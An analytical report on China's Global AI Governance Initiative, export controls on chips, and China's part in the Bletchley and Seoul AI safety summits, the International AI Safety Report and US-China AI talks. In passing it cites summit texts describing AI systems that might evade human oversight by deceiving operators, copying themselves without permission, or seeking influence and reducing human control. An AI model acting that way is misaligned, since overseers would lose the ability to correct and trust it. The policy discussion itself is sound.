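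The call to make AI technology available "under open-source terms" is newer and appears in none of the 2021 and 2022 papers. Companies in countries without powerful models of their own would gain from free access to other people's, and Huang thought China was falling behind on the most advanced systems. In a note to Huang's article, ChinaTalk's editors called the clause awkward because the Cyberspace Administration had recently blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The call for open source also conflicts with the safety clause. Once a developer has published a model for download, others can copy it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither recall it nor easily trace how people use it. China did not explain how it could meet both aims for a dangerous model.

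The fourth clause would change very little for most states, but it would mean abandoning the chip controls for the United States, a step no one in Washington was considering.

### Developing countries and a possible UN institution

In the last clause, China proposed a new body and called for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance. It also said that they should receive help to close the gap in AI and in the ability to govern it. Diplomats call such help capacity building. The clause does not specify an amount or a donor.

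China had asked for a stronger voice for developing countries in Zhang's July statement and again in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Proposal of the People's Republic of China on the Reform and Development* (2023), published on 13 September. The *Proposal* called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance but did not mention a new organization. Five weeks later, in the Initiative, China supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". An institution implies staff and offices. In February China had offered to help set up an international "mechanism", a looser term that could mean no more than regular meetings, and the ministry's account of Xi's BRICS remarks uses the same word.

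China preferred the UN before Sunak announced his plan, at least for governing digital technology as a whole. In the May paper, which has a section on AI, Beijing supported the UN's "leading role in global digital governance and rules-making". Sunak's announcement may still have encouraged Chinese officials to press for a UN role in governing AI specifically.

The commitment is also limited to supporting discussions at the UN, which any government could do by attending. China did not say whether the resulting institution must belong to the UN, what powers it should have or who would pay for it.

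### The chip rules of 17 October and the British summit

The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 17 October, the day before Xi spoke (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing*, 2023). It dropped the data-exchange test, which had let Nvidia keep selling the A800 to China. From 16 November, exporters would need a licence for any chip that exceeded either the existing speed threshold or a new limit on "performance density", the computing power per unit of chip area. The density limit makes it harder to evade the rules by combining smaller chips that each stay below the speed threshold.

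Exporters of certain chips just under the limits had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether they needed a licence. The department exempted chips for consumer products, though exporters still had to notify it about a few high-end gaming chips. It also stopped Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries by requiring a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. Similar restrictions now applied to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The department added more kinds of chipmaking equipment to the controls and put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its trade blacklist.

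Axios' *Biden administration announces new restrictions on exporting AI chips to China* (2023) quotes Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, as saying that the goal of the restrictions had not changed. Her department again cited military uses, such as faster planning in war, and human rights abuses, such as facial recognition surveillance. On the day of Xi's speech, China's commerce ministry protested that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security", China Daily reported. The state-run Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted the Initiative with an American "blockade". Digital Watch's *China launches global AI governance initiative* and the International Business Times noted that the restrictions and the Initiative were announced a day apart.

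The Initiative's fourth clause makes more sense as an answer to Washington's 2022 controls than to the new rules that tightened them. China had announced the October Forum by 13 September at the latest, and the wording about monopolies and coercion already existed in May. Officials could have changed a phrase overnight, but they are unlikely to have written and translated eleven clauses that quickly. The timing of the new rules happened to make the clause topical.

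The British summit is harder to rule out. Huang found the timing "striking", on the eve of both Bletchley and further G7 talks, and thought the launch helped China set the tone. The Forum marked the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road, so China had a reason to hold it that autumn regardless of Sunak's summit. But Beijing still chose to launch an AI text there. The obvious alternative was the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, an annual event that the Chinese government started in 2014, where Xi promoted the Initiative by video on 8 November. Choosing the Forum gave China an audience of presidents and prime ministers and let it publish its position before Bletchley opened. Either advantage was reason enough to choose the Forum, and no public document shows which one mattered to Xi.

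### First reactions

Early coverage focused on equality and opposition to blocs. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a privacy association's summary of the *South China Morning Post*'s report, mentions "equal rights" and the objection to exclusive groups but omits the testing system.

Chinese officials began using the text almost at once. Gao Lin, who headed the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, spoke at a national standards meeting from 1 to 4 November, which overlapped with the Bletchley summit. Gao proposed using the Initiative to guide Chinese technical standards and promoting it at major events, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. Companies often have to meet technical standards to sell their products, so standards could give the Initiative a practical effect that its own clauses do not.

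Gao and an industry ministry official, Liu Bochao, then briefed reporters from China, the United States, Britain, Russia, Japan and Singapore on 24 November. Geopolitechs' blog post *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* reproduces the state broadcaster's account. Gao criticised the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain, then asked, "If we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?" This goes further than the Initiative, which lists cooperation on risk and opposition to barriers without making one depend on the other. If Gao was stating policy, China's help with safety depended on access to chips. But China had signed the Bletchley Declaration three weeks earlier with the controls still in force, which suggests otherwise. At the same briefing, Liu welcomed a dialogue on AI that Beijing and Washington had just agreed to hold.

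Western analysts were interested but wary. The Diplomat's *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference* (2023) judged the Initiative "more a collection of vague proposals than concrete policy recommendations", while noting that many of the proposals had parallels in other countries, including the United States. The article suggested that the "capital-letter branding" might do more harm than good, because Washington and its allies had avoided endorsing earlier Chinese initiatives for fear of seeming to back a Chinese-led order. Huang was more hopeful and saw the attention to concrete security risks as an opening for cooperation. Huang argued that democracies should answer China's appeal to developing countries by offering them safe access to AI.

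There is little evidence of how other governments reacted in the first weeks. *Global Times* quoted no foreign government in support on launch day. It quoted Kairat Sarybay, the head of a 28-member Asian security forum, as hoping that China would help others with technology, but he had given that interview two days before Xi's speech. Japan was busy with the G7's own project. Asia Pacific Initiative's *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023) recounts that Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, joined Bletchley by video and promised a full Hiroshima policy framework by the end of the year. On 26 November American and British cybersecurity agencies published guidelines for building secure AI systems, which they had prepared with 21 other agencies and ministries from around the world, none of them Chinese.

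## China at Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain invited China to the summit at least four weeks before Xi announced the Initiative. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September 2023. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quotes him as saying that Britain could not "keep the UK public safe from the risks of AI" if it excluded one of the leading nations in AI. The government gave the same reason in a written parliamentary answer on 17 October, the day before Xi's speech (UK Parliament, 2023). China had accepted by 26 October, according to Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, but LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported that the government would wait and see.

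The Initiative therefore did not win China its place at Bletchley, and there is little sign that earlier Chinese statements about risk did. British ministers justified the invitation by pointing to China's strength in AI, and China would have met that test whatever its diplomats said.

But the invitation left open how much of the summit China could join. Britain had at first described the event as one for "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported in September, and Dowden was still "working through" what form China's participation would take. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), had already made Beijing's view known on 17 September, two days before Cleverly's statement. Xi may well have launched the Initiative while officials were still discussing the terms of China's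 participation.

The strategic reading therefore has to become a claim about the standing China sought once inside the summit. On this reading, China used the language of risk, and the Initiative itself, to gain a part in the important sessions, some influence over the wording, and recognition for its own project. The events of 1 and 2 November can show how much of this China obtained, but they are much weaker evidence of what it had wanted.

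### The argument over inviting Beijing

Cleverly's announcement came at an awkward time. On 30 August he had become the first British foreign secretary to visit Beijing in five years, but a series of security rows had since soured the mood in London. The Independent mentioned one, the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act.

The best-known opponent of China's invitation was Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister. In a letter the week before the summit, she said she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to withdraw it. She argued that "no reasonable person" could expect Beijing to keep to what the summit agreed, a phrase City A.M. used in its headline, *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that critics had likened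 the policy to "appeasement". Other members of Parliament worried that a technological rival and possible military threat would sit in on meetings about sensitive technology.

Truss's objection is weaker against a declaration that binds nobody, since China could hardly break it. But that also weakens Sunak's case, because a promise that nobody can break achieves little. The worry about sensitive technology applied mainly to the testing of unreleased models, and Britain addressed it by keeping China out of the testing agreement.

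Sunak answered critics of China's invitation in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes him as saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted that inviting China had not been the easy choice. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, his AI minister, Viscount Camrose, gave a more specific reason for including China, saying it would not be safe for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another.

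Outside government, several experts whom the research centre GovAI consulted before the summit thought it might be a fleeting chance to bring China into global AI governance, according to GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*. This was because China was likely to remain outside the OECD and the G7, and its AI policy might stay malleable only for a while. Chatham House pointed out that China already had detailed AI regulations, which would affect the technology abroad as well as at home. It also noted that Britain's 2023 foreign policy review had left room for constructive relations with Beijing, depending on Beijing's behaviour.

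Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, called China one of the two major players in frontier AI at the time. But he also said that ChatGPT sometimes did better than Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, even when prompted in Chinese. Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, quotes both remarks. Ding expected heavy Chinese investment to narrow the gap, so the case for inviting China depended partly on what its companies could build later.

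The evidence on allied governments is thinner. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short digest of press reporting, lists Japan, the United States and the European Union as resisting China's attendance. It adds that Britain might limit China to policy discussions and keep it out of the main diplomatic events. A press digest is weak evidence about private diplomacy, but Britain did something close to what it describes. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, both attended the summit.

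### Wu Zhaohui's speech

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He spoke at the opening session on 1 November and shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, whose department had tightened the chip controls two weeks earlier. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) quotes Raimondo as saying that even competing nations "can and must search for global solutions to global problems".

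Much of Wu's speech came straight from the Initiative. In the official translation that Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters, Wu upheld "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefits", said countries of every size have equal rights to AI, and called for AI technology to be open source. These are the opening sentences of the Initiative's fourth clause, in the same order and with few changes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organization that took part in the summit, adds that Wu asked for stronger risk management and a greater voice for developing countries. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, put his call for human control of AI in its headline, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

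The fourth clause also condemns exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures". Neither complaint appears in these reports of the speech, so Wu seems to have stated the principle without the accusation. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, nonetheless told Henshall that the line about every nation's right to AI alluded to the chip controls. Drexel also noticed the defence of open source, which benefits China and which some people in the West were starting to question on safety grounds.

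Wu also left out China's proposal for the UN. He offered to contribute to an "international mechanism" with broad participation, returning to the looser wording China had used in February. He may have thought it rude or useless to promote a different venue at his host's own summit. Either way, he adapted the message to a Western audience. The strategic reading would lead us to expect this, but any competent diplomat would have done the same.

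The accounts differ on frontier AI. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* reports that Wu called for countries to work together against unintended harms from frontier models, a subject the Initiative does not mention. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, carried on the Chinese government's Belt and Road website, refers only to managing technological risk in general and does not mention the declaration that China agreed to that day. It reports that the delegation had promoted the Initiative, planned bilateral talks, and was also ready to work with others on Xi's three earlier global initiatives.

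Other Chinese participants attended besides Wu. The UK government's list of attendees includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI names Alibaba, Tencent and its own chief executive, Brian Tse. They were a small part of a gathering that had grown to about 150 people. Several well-known Chinese scientists had just signed warnings about advanced AI with Western colleagues, and Drexel thought they might have cleared this with officials first.

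### How the declaration took shape

Britain had sent participants a draft of the declaration dated 16 October, two days before Xi's speech, and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes long passages from the draft, which already contained the phrase "even catastrophic, harm" and the concern about biotechnology and cyberattacks. Nobody has said whether a copy had reached Beijing before Xi spoke, but two days would have been very little time to borrow from it, and the Initiative contains none of its distinctive wording.

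The final declaration is slightly milder than the draft. Britain's draft described AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The signatories settled on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which means roughly that a system might not do what people want. They also replaced "dangerous" with "significant" or "harmful" in several places, but kept "catastrophic". No published record shows who asked for the milder language, which could have been China or any of the other governments.

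Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, and New Zealand joined a year later. They committed to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and to developing policies suited to those risks in their own countries. They also encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and reduce potentially harmful capabilities. The declaration contains no penalties and no deadlines, apart from an intention to meet again in 2024.

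Indonesia, Kenya and Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after their presidents attended the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. Attending the Forum did not commit them to the Initiative, but evidently neither China nor Britain made them choose sides.

### The two texts side by side

The table compares the declaration with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English version of the Initiative. The last column shows where they overlap and who used the shared idea earlier.

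| Subject | The Initiative, 18 October | The Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Overlap and earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse by terrorists and criminals, loss of human control, bias, disinformation, interference in other states | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology; "catastrophic" harm; bias; disinformation | Human control: China, for weapons in 2021 and for all AI in 2022 |
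| Who is responsible | Developers should keep AI explainable, traceable and under control; countries should set up tests graded by risk | All actors, with a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers of frontier AI to test for safety | Rules graded by risk: the EU, in its draft AI Act of April 2021 |
| Venue | Discussions at the UN on a new institution | "Existing international fora", other initiatives and future summits | Broad participation: China, in February 2023; Sunak spoke of allies in June |
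| Sovereignty | Respect for other states' sovereignty and laws, and for differences in policy | Not mentioned, but policies may vary with "national circumstances" | National differences: China, in 2022, though "national circumstances" is a stock phrase of climate diplomacy |
| Technology access | Equal rights to AI, open source, no exclusive groups or coercive measures | No equivalent | None |
| Developing countries | A stronger voice, and assistance to close the gap in AI and its governance | Support for "AI capacity building" and for closing the "development gap" | Help with AI governance: China, in 2021, following much older UN language |

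Britain did not necessarily copy China, even though China comes first in most rows, because nearly everything the texts share was already in general circulation. The Initiative's "people-centered" and the declaration's "human-centric" both resemble the "human-centred" AI of the G20's 2019 principles, which Britain and China had each endorsed. Participation is the issue on which Britain came closest to moving towards Beijing's position. Sunak began in June with like-minded allies and ended with a text that repeatedly uses the word "inclusive", which he could hardly have avoided after inviting China.

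The two governments did not take up each other's most distinctive demands. Britain and its allies conceded nothing on chips, and the declaration mentions the UN only in connection with its Sustainable Development Goals. The signatories promised five times, in slightly varying words, to work through existing forums and "other relevant initiatives", which a Chinese diplomat could take to mean the UN and a Japanese diplomat the G7.

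China did, however, endorse points that it had not made in its own AI papers. It accepted that the most capable general-purpose models carry particular risks and that the harm could be catastrophic. It also accepted two references to human rights, whereas the Initiative refers only to "rights and interests". Sihao Huang gave Henshall a reason not to make too much of this, observing that China's research on surveillance was somewhat at odds with the values it signs up to in many international agreements.

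On its own, China's signature fits both the strategic and the sincere-concern readings. A government worried about catastrophic misuse would have wanted to sign, and one that only wanted to be present had no reason to refuse. The separate-tracks reading explains the Initiative and most of Wu's speech well, but it does little to explain why China endorsed a text built around others' concerns.

### The second day

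On 2 November, Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives from governments around the world". Sunak called the resulting agreement on testing AI models a landmark, but China was not a party to it.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Ten companies also took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French firm Mistral, but not Alibaba or Tencent. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. The tests would cover threats to national security and public safety, and serious harm to society. The governments also planned to invest in their own expertise, work towards common methods and, where safe, share results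 with other countries where companies intended to offer the model.

Britain contributed by launching its AI Safety Institute, which aimed to be ready in time to test the next generation of models. The agreement was voluntary, but it was more substantial than the declaration because it had staff and a task.

Eighteen of the 28 countries behind the declaration were missing from this list, including India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. China was therefore not formally singled out. But a group of the G7 and three close partners closely matches what Beijing means by an exclusive group, and the statement refers to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests". The participants did say they would seek to include more countries and help developing ones build the capacity to test.

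Reuters reported on 2 November that China's representatives took no part in the second day of talks, and NDTV's *At UK's AI Summit Developers, Governments Agree On Testing To Manage Risks* said the same. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that China's science ministry contradicted this the following day, telling reporters that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on the Thursday. He had not appeared on Britain's list, in the official handshakes or in the group photograph. The ministry referred reporters to the British when asked why, and a British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries.

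It is still unclear which meeting this was. Reuters took it to be the leaders' session, but the British summary of the summit also mentions commitments by digital ministers, so Wu may have been at a separate meeting for them.

Dowden had offered a partial explanation on television the day before, saying that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters raised another possibility, that Wu was too junior to meet a vice-president and a prime minister.

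Outsiders do not know whether Britain ever offered China a place in the testing agreement, and what China's absence implies about its motives depends on the answer. If Britain did and China declined, Beijing turned down the one part of the summit that involved practical work on safety, which weakens the case that its concern was sincere. If Britain never offered, the absence is evidence about the motives of Britain and its allies instead. The Chinese ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the proposal, which might suggest that somebody had made one. The wording about aligned interests suggests that nobody had, as does the awkwardness of asking Washington to share test results on its best models with a country from which it was withholding chips. China was not opposed to testing as such, since the Initiative calls for it.

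### Gains and complaints

At his closing press conference, Sunak said that some people had said he should not invite China and others that he would never reach an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". He presented the result as proof that Britain could bring together the United States, China and the European Union. He was more modest when talking to Elon Musk afterwards, calling China's signature "a good start". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* also gave him credit, but said that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership and might not do so again.

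Two articles in China's state-run Global Times assessed the summit before it began. *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) presented the invitation itself as the main achievement and doubted that the meeting would accomplish much. *AI summit a litmus test for UK approach toward China* argued that the West could not write norms for AI without Chinese input, even as Washington tightened its controls. Xinhua reported that the Chinese delegation at Bletchley called the summit an important platform for dialogue.

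On the strategic reading, China's gains were real but limited. It spoke at the opening, was named on the declaration and, like the other countries present, could send a representative to the panel advising on a new scientific report about frontier AI. The UK government's summary of the summit, published on 2 November, names the Initiative as one of several national and regional efforts, alongside a South Korean proposal and the African Union's work on a continental strategy. It also lists China's domestic AI framework beside the EU's AI Act. The summary records a debate on open-source models, in which some participants stressed the danger and others the benefits for innovation and transparency.

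Any large country that attended would have received most of this. The exception is the mention of the Initiative, because China needed a text of its own before anyone could cite it. A British government document listed the Chinese plan fifteen days after its launch, which was a small success for China. But China obtained no relief from the chip controls, no support for a UN institution and no public place among the countries that would do the testing.

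Britain also tried to appeal to developing countries. With Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, it announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, whereas the Initiative had promised help without naming a sum. The summit's agenda still annoyed some people in developing countries. A researcher with a state-funded AI group in Chile wrote on an LSE blog that nobody in the group studied "rogue robots", while almost half worked on environmental problems such as data centres and resource extraction. The researcher also thought China was engaging developing countries much more decisively.

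Others dismissed the event as symbolic. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized a clear lack of steps towards regulation. Drexel warned against concluding that Washington and Beijing were coming together. He said the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. He added that American diplomats had often tried to separate shared problems such as climate change or space debris from the wider rivalry, but felt that China always brought the rivalry back in. Joining talks on safety might at least give China time to develop its own AI.

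Drexel saw one way self-interest could make China more cooperative. If its leaders decided that the chip controls had left China unable to catch up with American AI, they might favour strict international safety rules to slow the Americans down. A government could then argue sincerely for safety measures for reasons that had little to do with safety, which makes its motives hard to infer from its policies.

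Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, disagreed about the prospects. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms when they agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and that a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was enough. The comparison somewhat overstates what Bletchley achieved, since the treaty created binding duties and inspectors check compliance with it. But Trager's claim was more limited. He thought later summits could be a useful forum alongside the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing, and he doubted that export controls would be enough to govern the technology.

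Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, conceded a week after the summit that Britain had not come close to solving every problem, but he called the outcome a major diplomatic breakthrough. The best argument for that view is that the declaration gave governments a common point of reference. Before November 2023, the United States and China had not both agreed to any document that described catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI as a shared concern. Afterwards, an official in either country could cite one. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, later did so in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, which lists the Initiative and the signature at Bletchley together as China's contributions to managing future AI risks and does not suggest that the two might compete.

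Some evidence suggests that the summit also had an effect inside China. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study describes how, after Bletchley and the creation of the British and American institutes, a group of well-connected Chinese experts began building a body that could represent China on frontier AI risks. They had to make it fit Chinese politics, where economic growth still came first. Beijing gave up nothing by signing, but its signature may still have helped the experts by letting them present their concerns as something the government had already endorsed.

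## The Seoul summit and the UN resolutions, 2024

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit of the Bletchley process on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts reused the Bletchley guest list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

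The invitation determined which texts China could sign. Leaders agreed on the Seoul Declaration and an annex about the science of AI safety, while ministers agreed on a longer Seoul Ministerial Statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2024). The European Union and ten countries (the G7, Australia, South Korea and Singapore) signed the leaders' texts. The same group had made the testing agreement at Bletchley without China.

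Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, the only text open to China, but China did not. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release from the summit's last day, noted that China had attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, but did not explain why it had not signed. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks and did not sign, but also gave no reason.

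Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul. China seems to have been the only Bletchley signatory that attended the Seoul meeting and did not sign. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments, including China, as the main participants in the ministers' sessions, and the other 18 all signed.

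The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was much more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers wrote that a model could be severely dangerous if it could give real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

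China may have objected to the ministers' statement because it drew on work from which Britain and its allies had excluded China. The ministers accepted an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models built in their countries, an idea that came from the testing agreement at Bletchley. They also gave AI safety institutes a "unique role" in international cooperation when China had no such institute. Beijing may also have worried that others would use agreed thresholds to justify restrictions on Chinese models. The clause on evading oversight and the treatment of developing countries are less likely obstacles. China had asked for human control of AI since 2022, South Korea had added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and the statement promised capacity building. These explanations are guesses from the text, and a dispute over a single phrase could also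 have kept China from accepting it.

China's decision not to sign is hard to reconcile with the view that its concern was sincere, because the statement was the first summit text to describe that concern in detail. It is no easier to reconcile with the simplest strategic explanation, that China merely wanted to keep its seat at the summits. The statement bound nobody, so China could have signed again while giving up almost nothing. Perhaps Beijing had concluded that its first signature had gained it very little, as the repeated guest list suggests.

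### Zhipu's promise and the network of institutes

On the opening day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced safety commitments from 16 AI companies, including one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, which develops large language models in Beijing. *New voluntary commitments* reproduces the text, in which the companies promised that before the summit in France they would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The UK government explained that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or release a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

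The commitment Zhipu signed was a stronger promise than any government made that week, although each company would judge its own risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign. Tencent attended the ministers' sessions but did not sign, and neither did Alibaba. It is not known whether Zhipu asked for Beijing's permission, so its signature is better evidence of the company's position than of the state's. Despite the commitment, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, accusing it of helping to modernize China's military.

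The annex that leaders signed on 21 May, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), had more lasting effects than the declaration. It opens by recalling the Bletchley testing agreement. The ten countries and the EU then affirmed the importance of coordinating their work on AI safety science, which they intended to do by linking their safety institutes in a network. Britain and the United States already had institutes, Japan had launched one in February, and South Korea and Canada had announced theirs. The EU planned to use the office it had created under its AI Act. CSIS judged that the idea of a safety institute had "reached significant international scale".

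Institutes that use different tests cannot easily compare results, and companies that sell the same model in several countries would rather not face a different set of tests in each. The signatories of the ministers' statement therefore planned to share good practice and testing datasets, and to write common guidelines. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, promised to convene the institutes in San Francisco later in the year, according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

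The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya's membership meant that the group was not made up entirely of rich allies. But the practical side of the Bletchley process, which had the laboratories and budgets, was now organised through a network that excluded China, one of the two leading AI powers. The Chinese experts who were building a counterpart at home had no assurance that the network would work with it.

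### The scientific report

China continued to take part in one project that came out of Bletchley, a scientific review of what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how developers can reduce the danger. The governments at Bletchley had asked for the review, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it. The interim edition came out on 17 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, titled *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

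Around 30 governments, with the EU and the UN, each nominated an expert to a panel that advised the writers. China nominated Yi Zeng, the scientist who had warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI might lead to human extinction. He served on the panel for the interim and first full editions. Two computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Concordia AI was also among ten academic and civil society groups invited to Seoul, where participants in one session discussed the interim findings (Concordia AI).

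Under the project's rules, Bengio and the writers decided what went into the report. The panel could comment but had no veto, so China did not commit itself to any of the conclusions by nominating an expert. The reports made cautious claims about the most extreme danger, that people would lose control of AI. The interim edition recorded that experts disagreed about how likely this was.

China did not sign the ministers' statement, which welcomed the interim report and looked forward to the final one, but it left its expert on the report's panel. By the second edition, China and the United States had reversed positions. China was still among the countries backing the report in February 2026, while the United States, which had nominated an adviser to the first full edition, withheld its support. Staying on the panel required little more of China than one scientist's time. But it offered less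 diplomatic reward than any other part of the Bletchley process, since few politicians notice an advisory panel, so China's participation is modest evidence of real interest in the subject.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials should hold bilateral talks on the risks of advanced AI. The officials' meeting took six months to arrange.

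Chinese and American delegations finally met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, one week before the Seoul summit. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. Geopolitechs published China's account and summarized the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". The Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese protested against American restrictions and argued that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. They thus raised both of the Initiative's political demands, although the meeting was supposed to be about risk. No second round took place before Biden left office.

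The year's only concrete result concerned nuclear weapons. China had argued since 2021 that people must keep control of weapons that use AI, but it was slow to apply the principle to its own arsenal. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that the White House had earlier disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment.

In September 2024, South Korea hosted a separate summit on military AI. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted a non-binding plan that included human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not join them, according to *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report in Fortune. China had supported a similar but more general appeal at the previous year's meeting. Asked about the decision not to join, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said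 that China had explained its principles to the summit and that the Initiative gave "a systemic view" of its proposals. According to Fox News, she did not say why China had not adopted the plan.

Mao's answer shows that when China turned down a document others had written, its spokesperson could point to China's own Initiative instead, a use the Initiative's text does not suggest. It was a poor substitute in this case because it contains nothing about nuclear weapons.

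Two months later China accepted the principle. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments announced that the leaders had affirmed the need for people, not AI, to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently. The statement includes no way to check compliance, and no one had shown that either country wanted to hand such decisions to a machine. Still, it was a small exception to China's suspension of arms control talks with the United States, which had begun in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

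It is unclear why Xi agreed in Lima to something his diplomats had declined in Seoul. The September plan covered much besides nuclear weapons, and China may have objected to another part of it. The setting may also have mattered. In Seoul, China would have been one of 60 signatories to a text that South Korea and its partners had prepared, whereas in Lima Xi and Biden spoke as the heads of two nuclear powers. If so, Beijing was more willing to talk about grave risks when doing so confirmed its status. That would support the strategic reading, but it would also suggest that the desire for status can produce useful agreements about risk.

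### Two resolutions at the General Assembly

In March 2024 the United States brought the first resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, ending any monopoly China had on the UN as a venue for AI. It submitted the draft on 11 March with 54 other countries, including Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Zambia, but not yet China. American diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries on the wording, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. When the Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March, it had 123 co-sponsors, including China.

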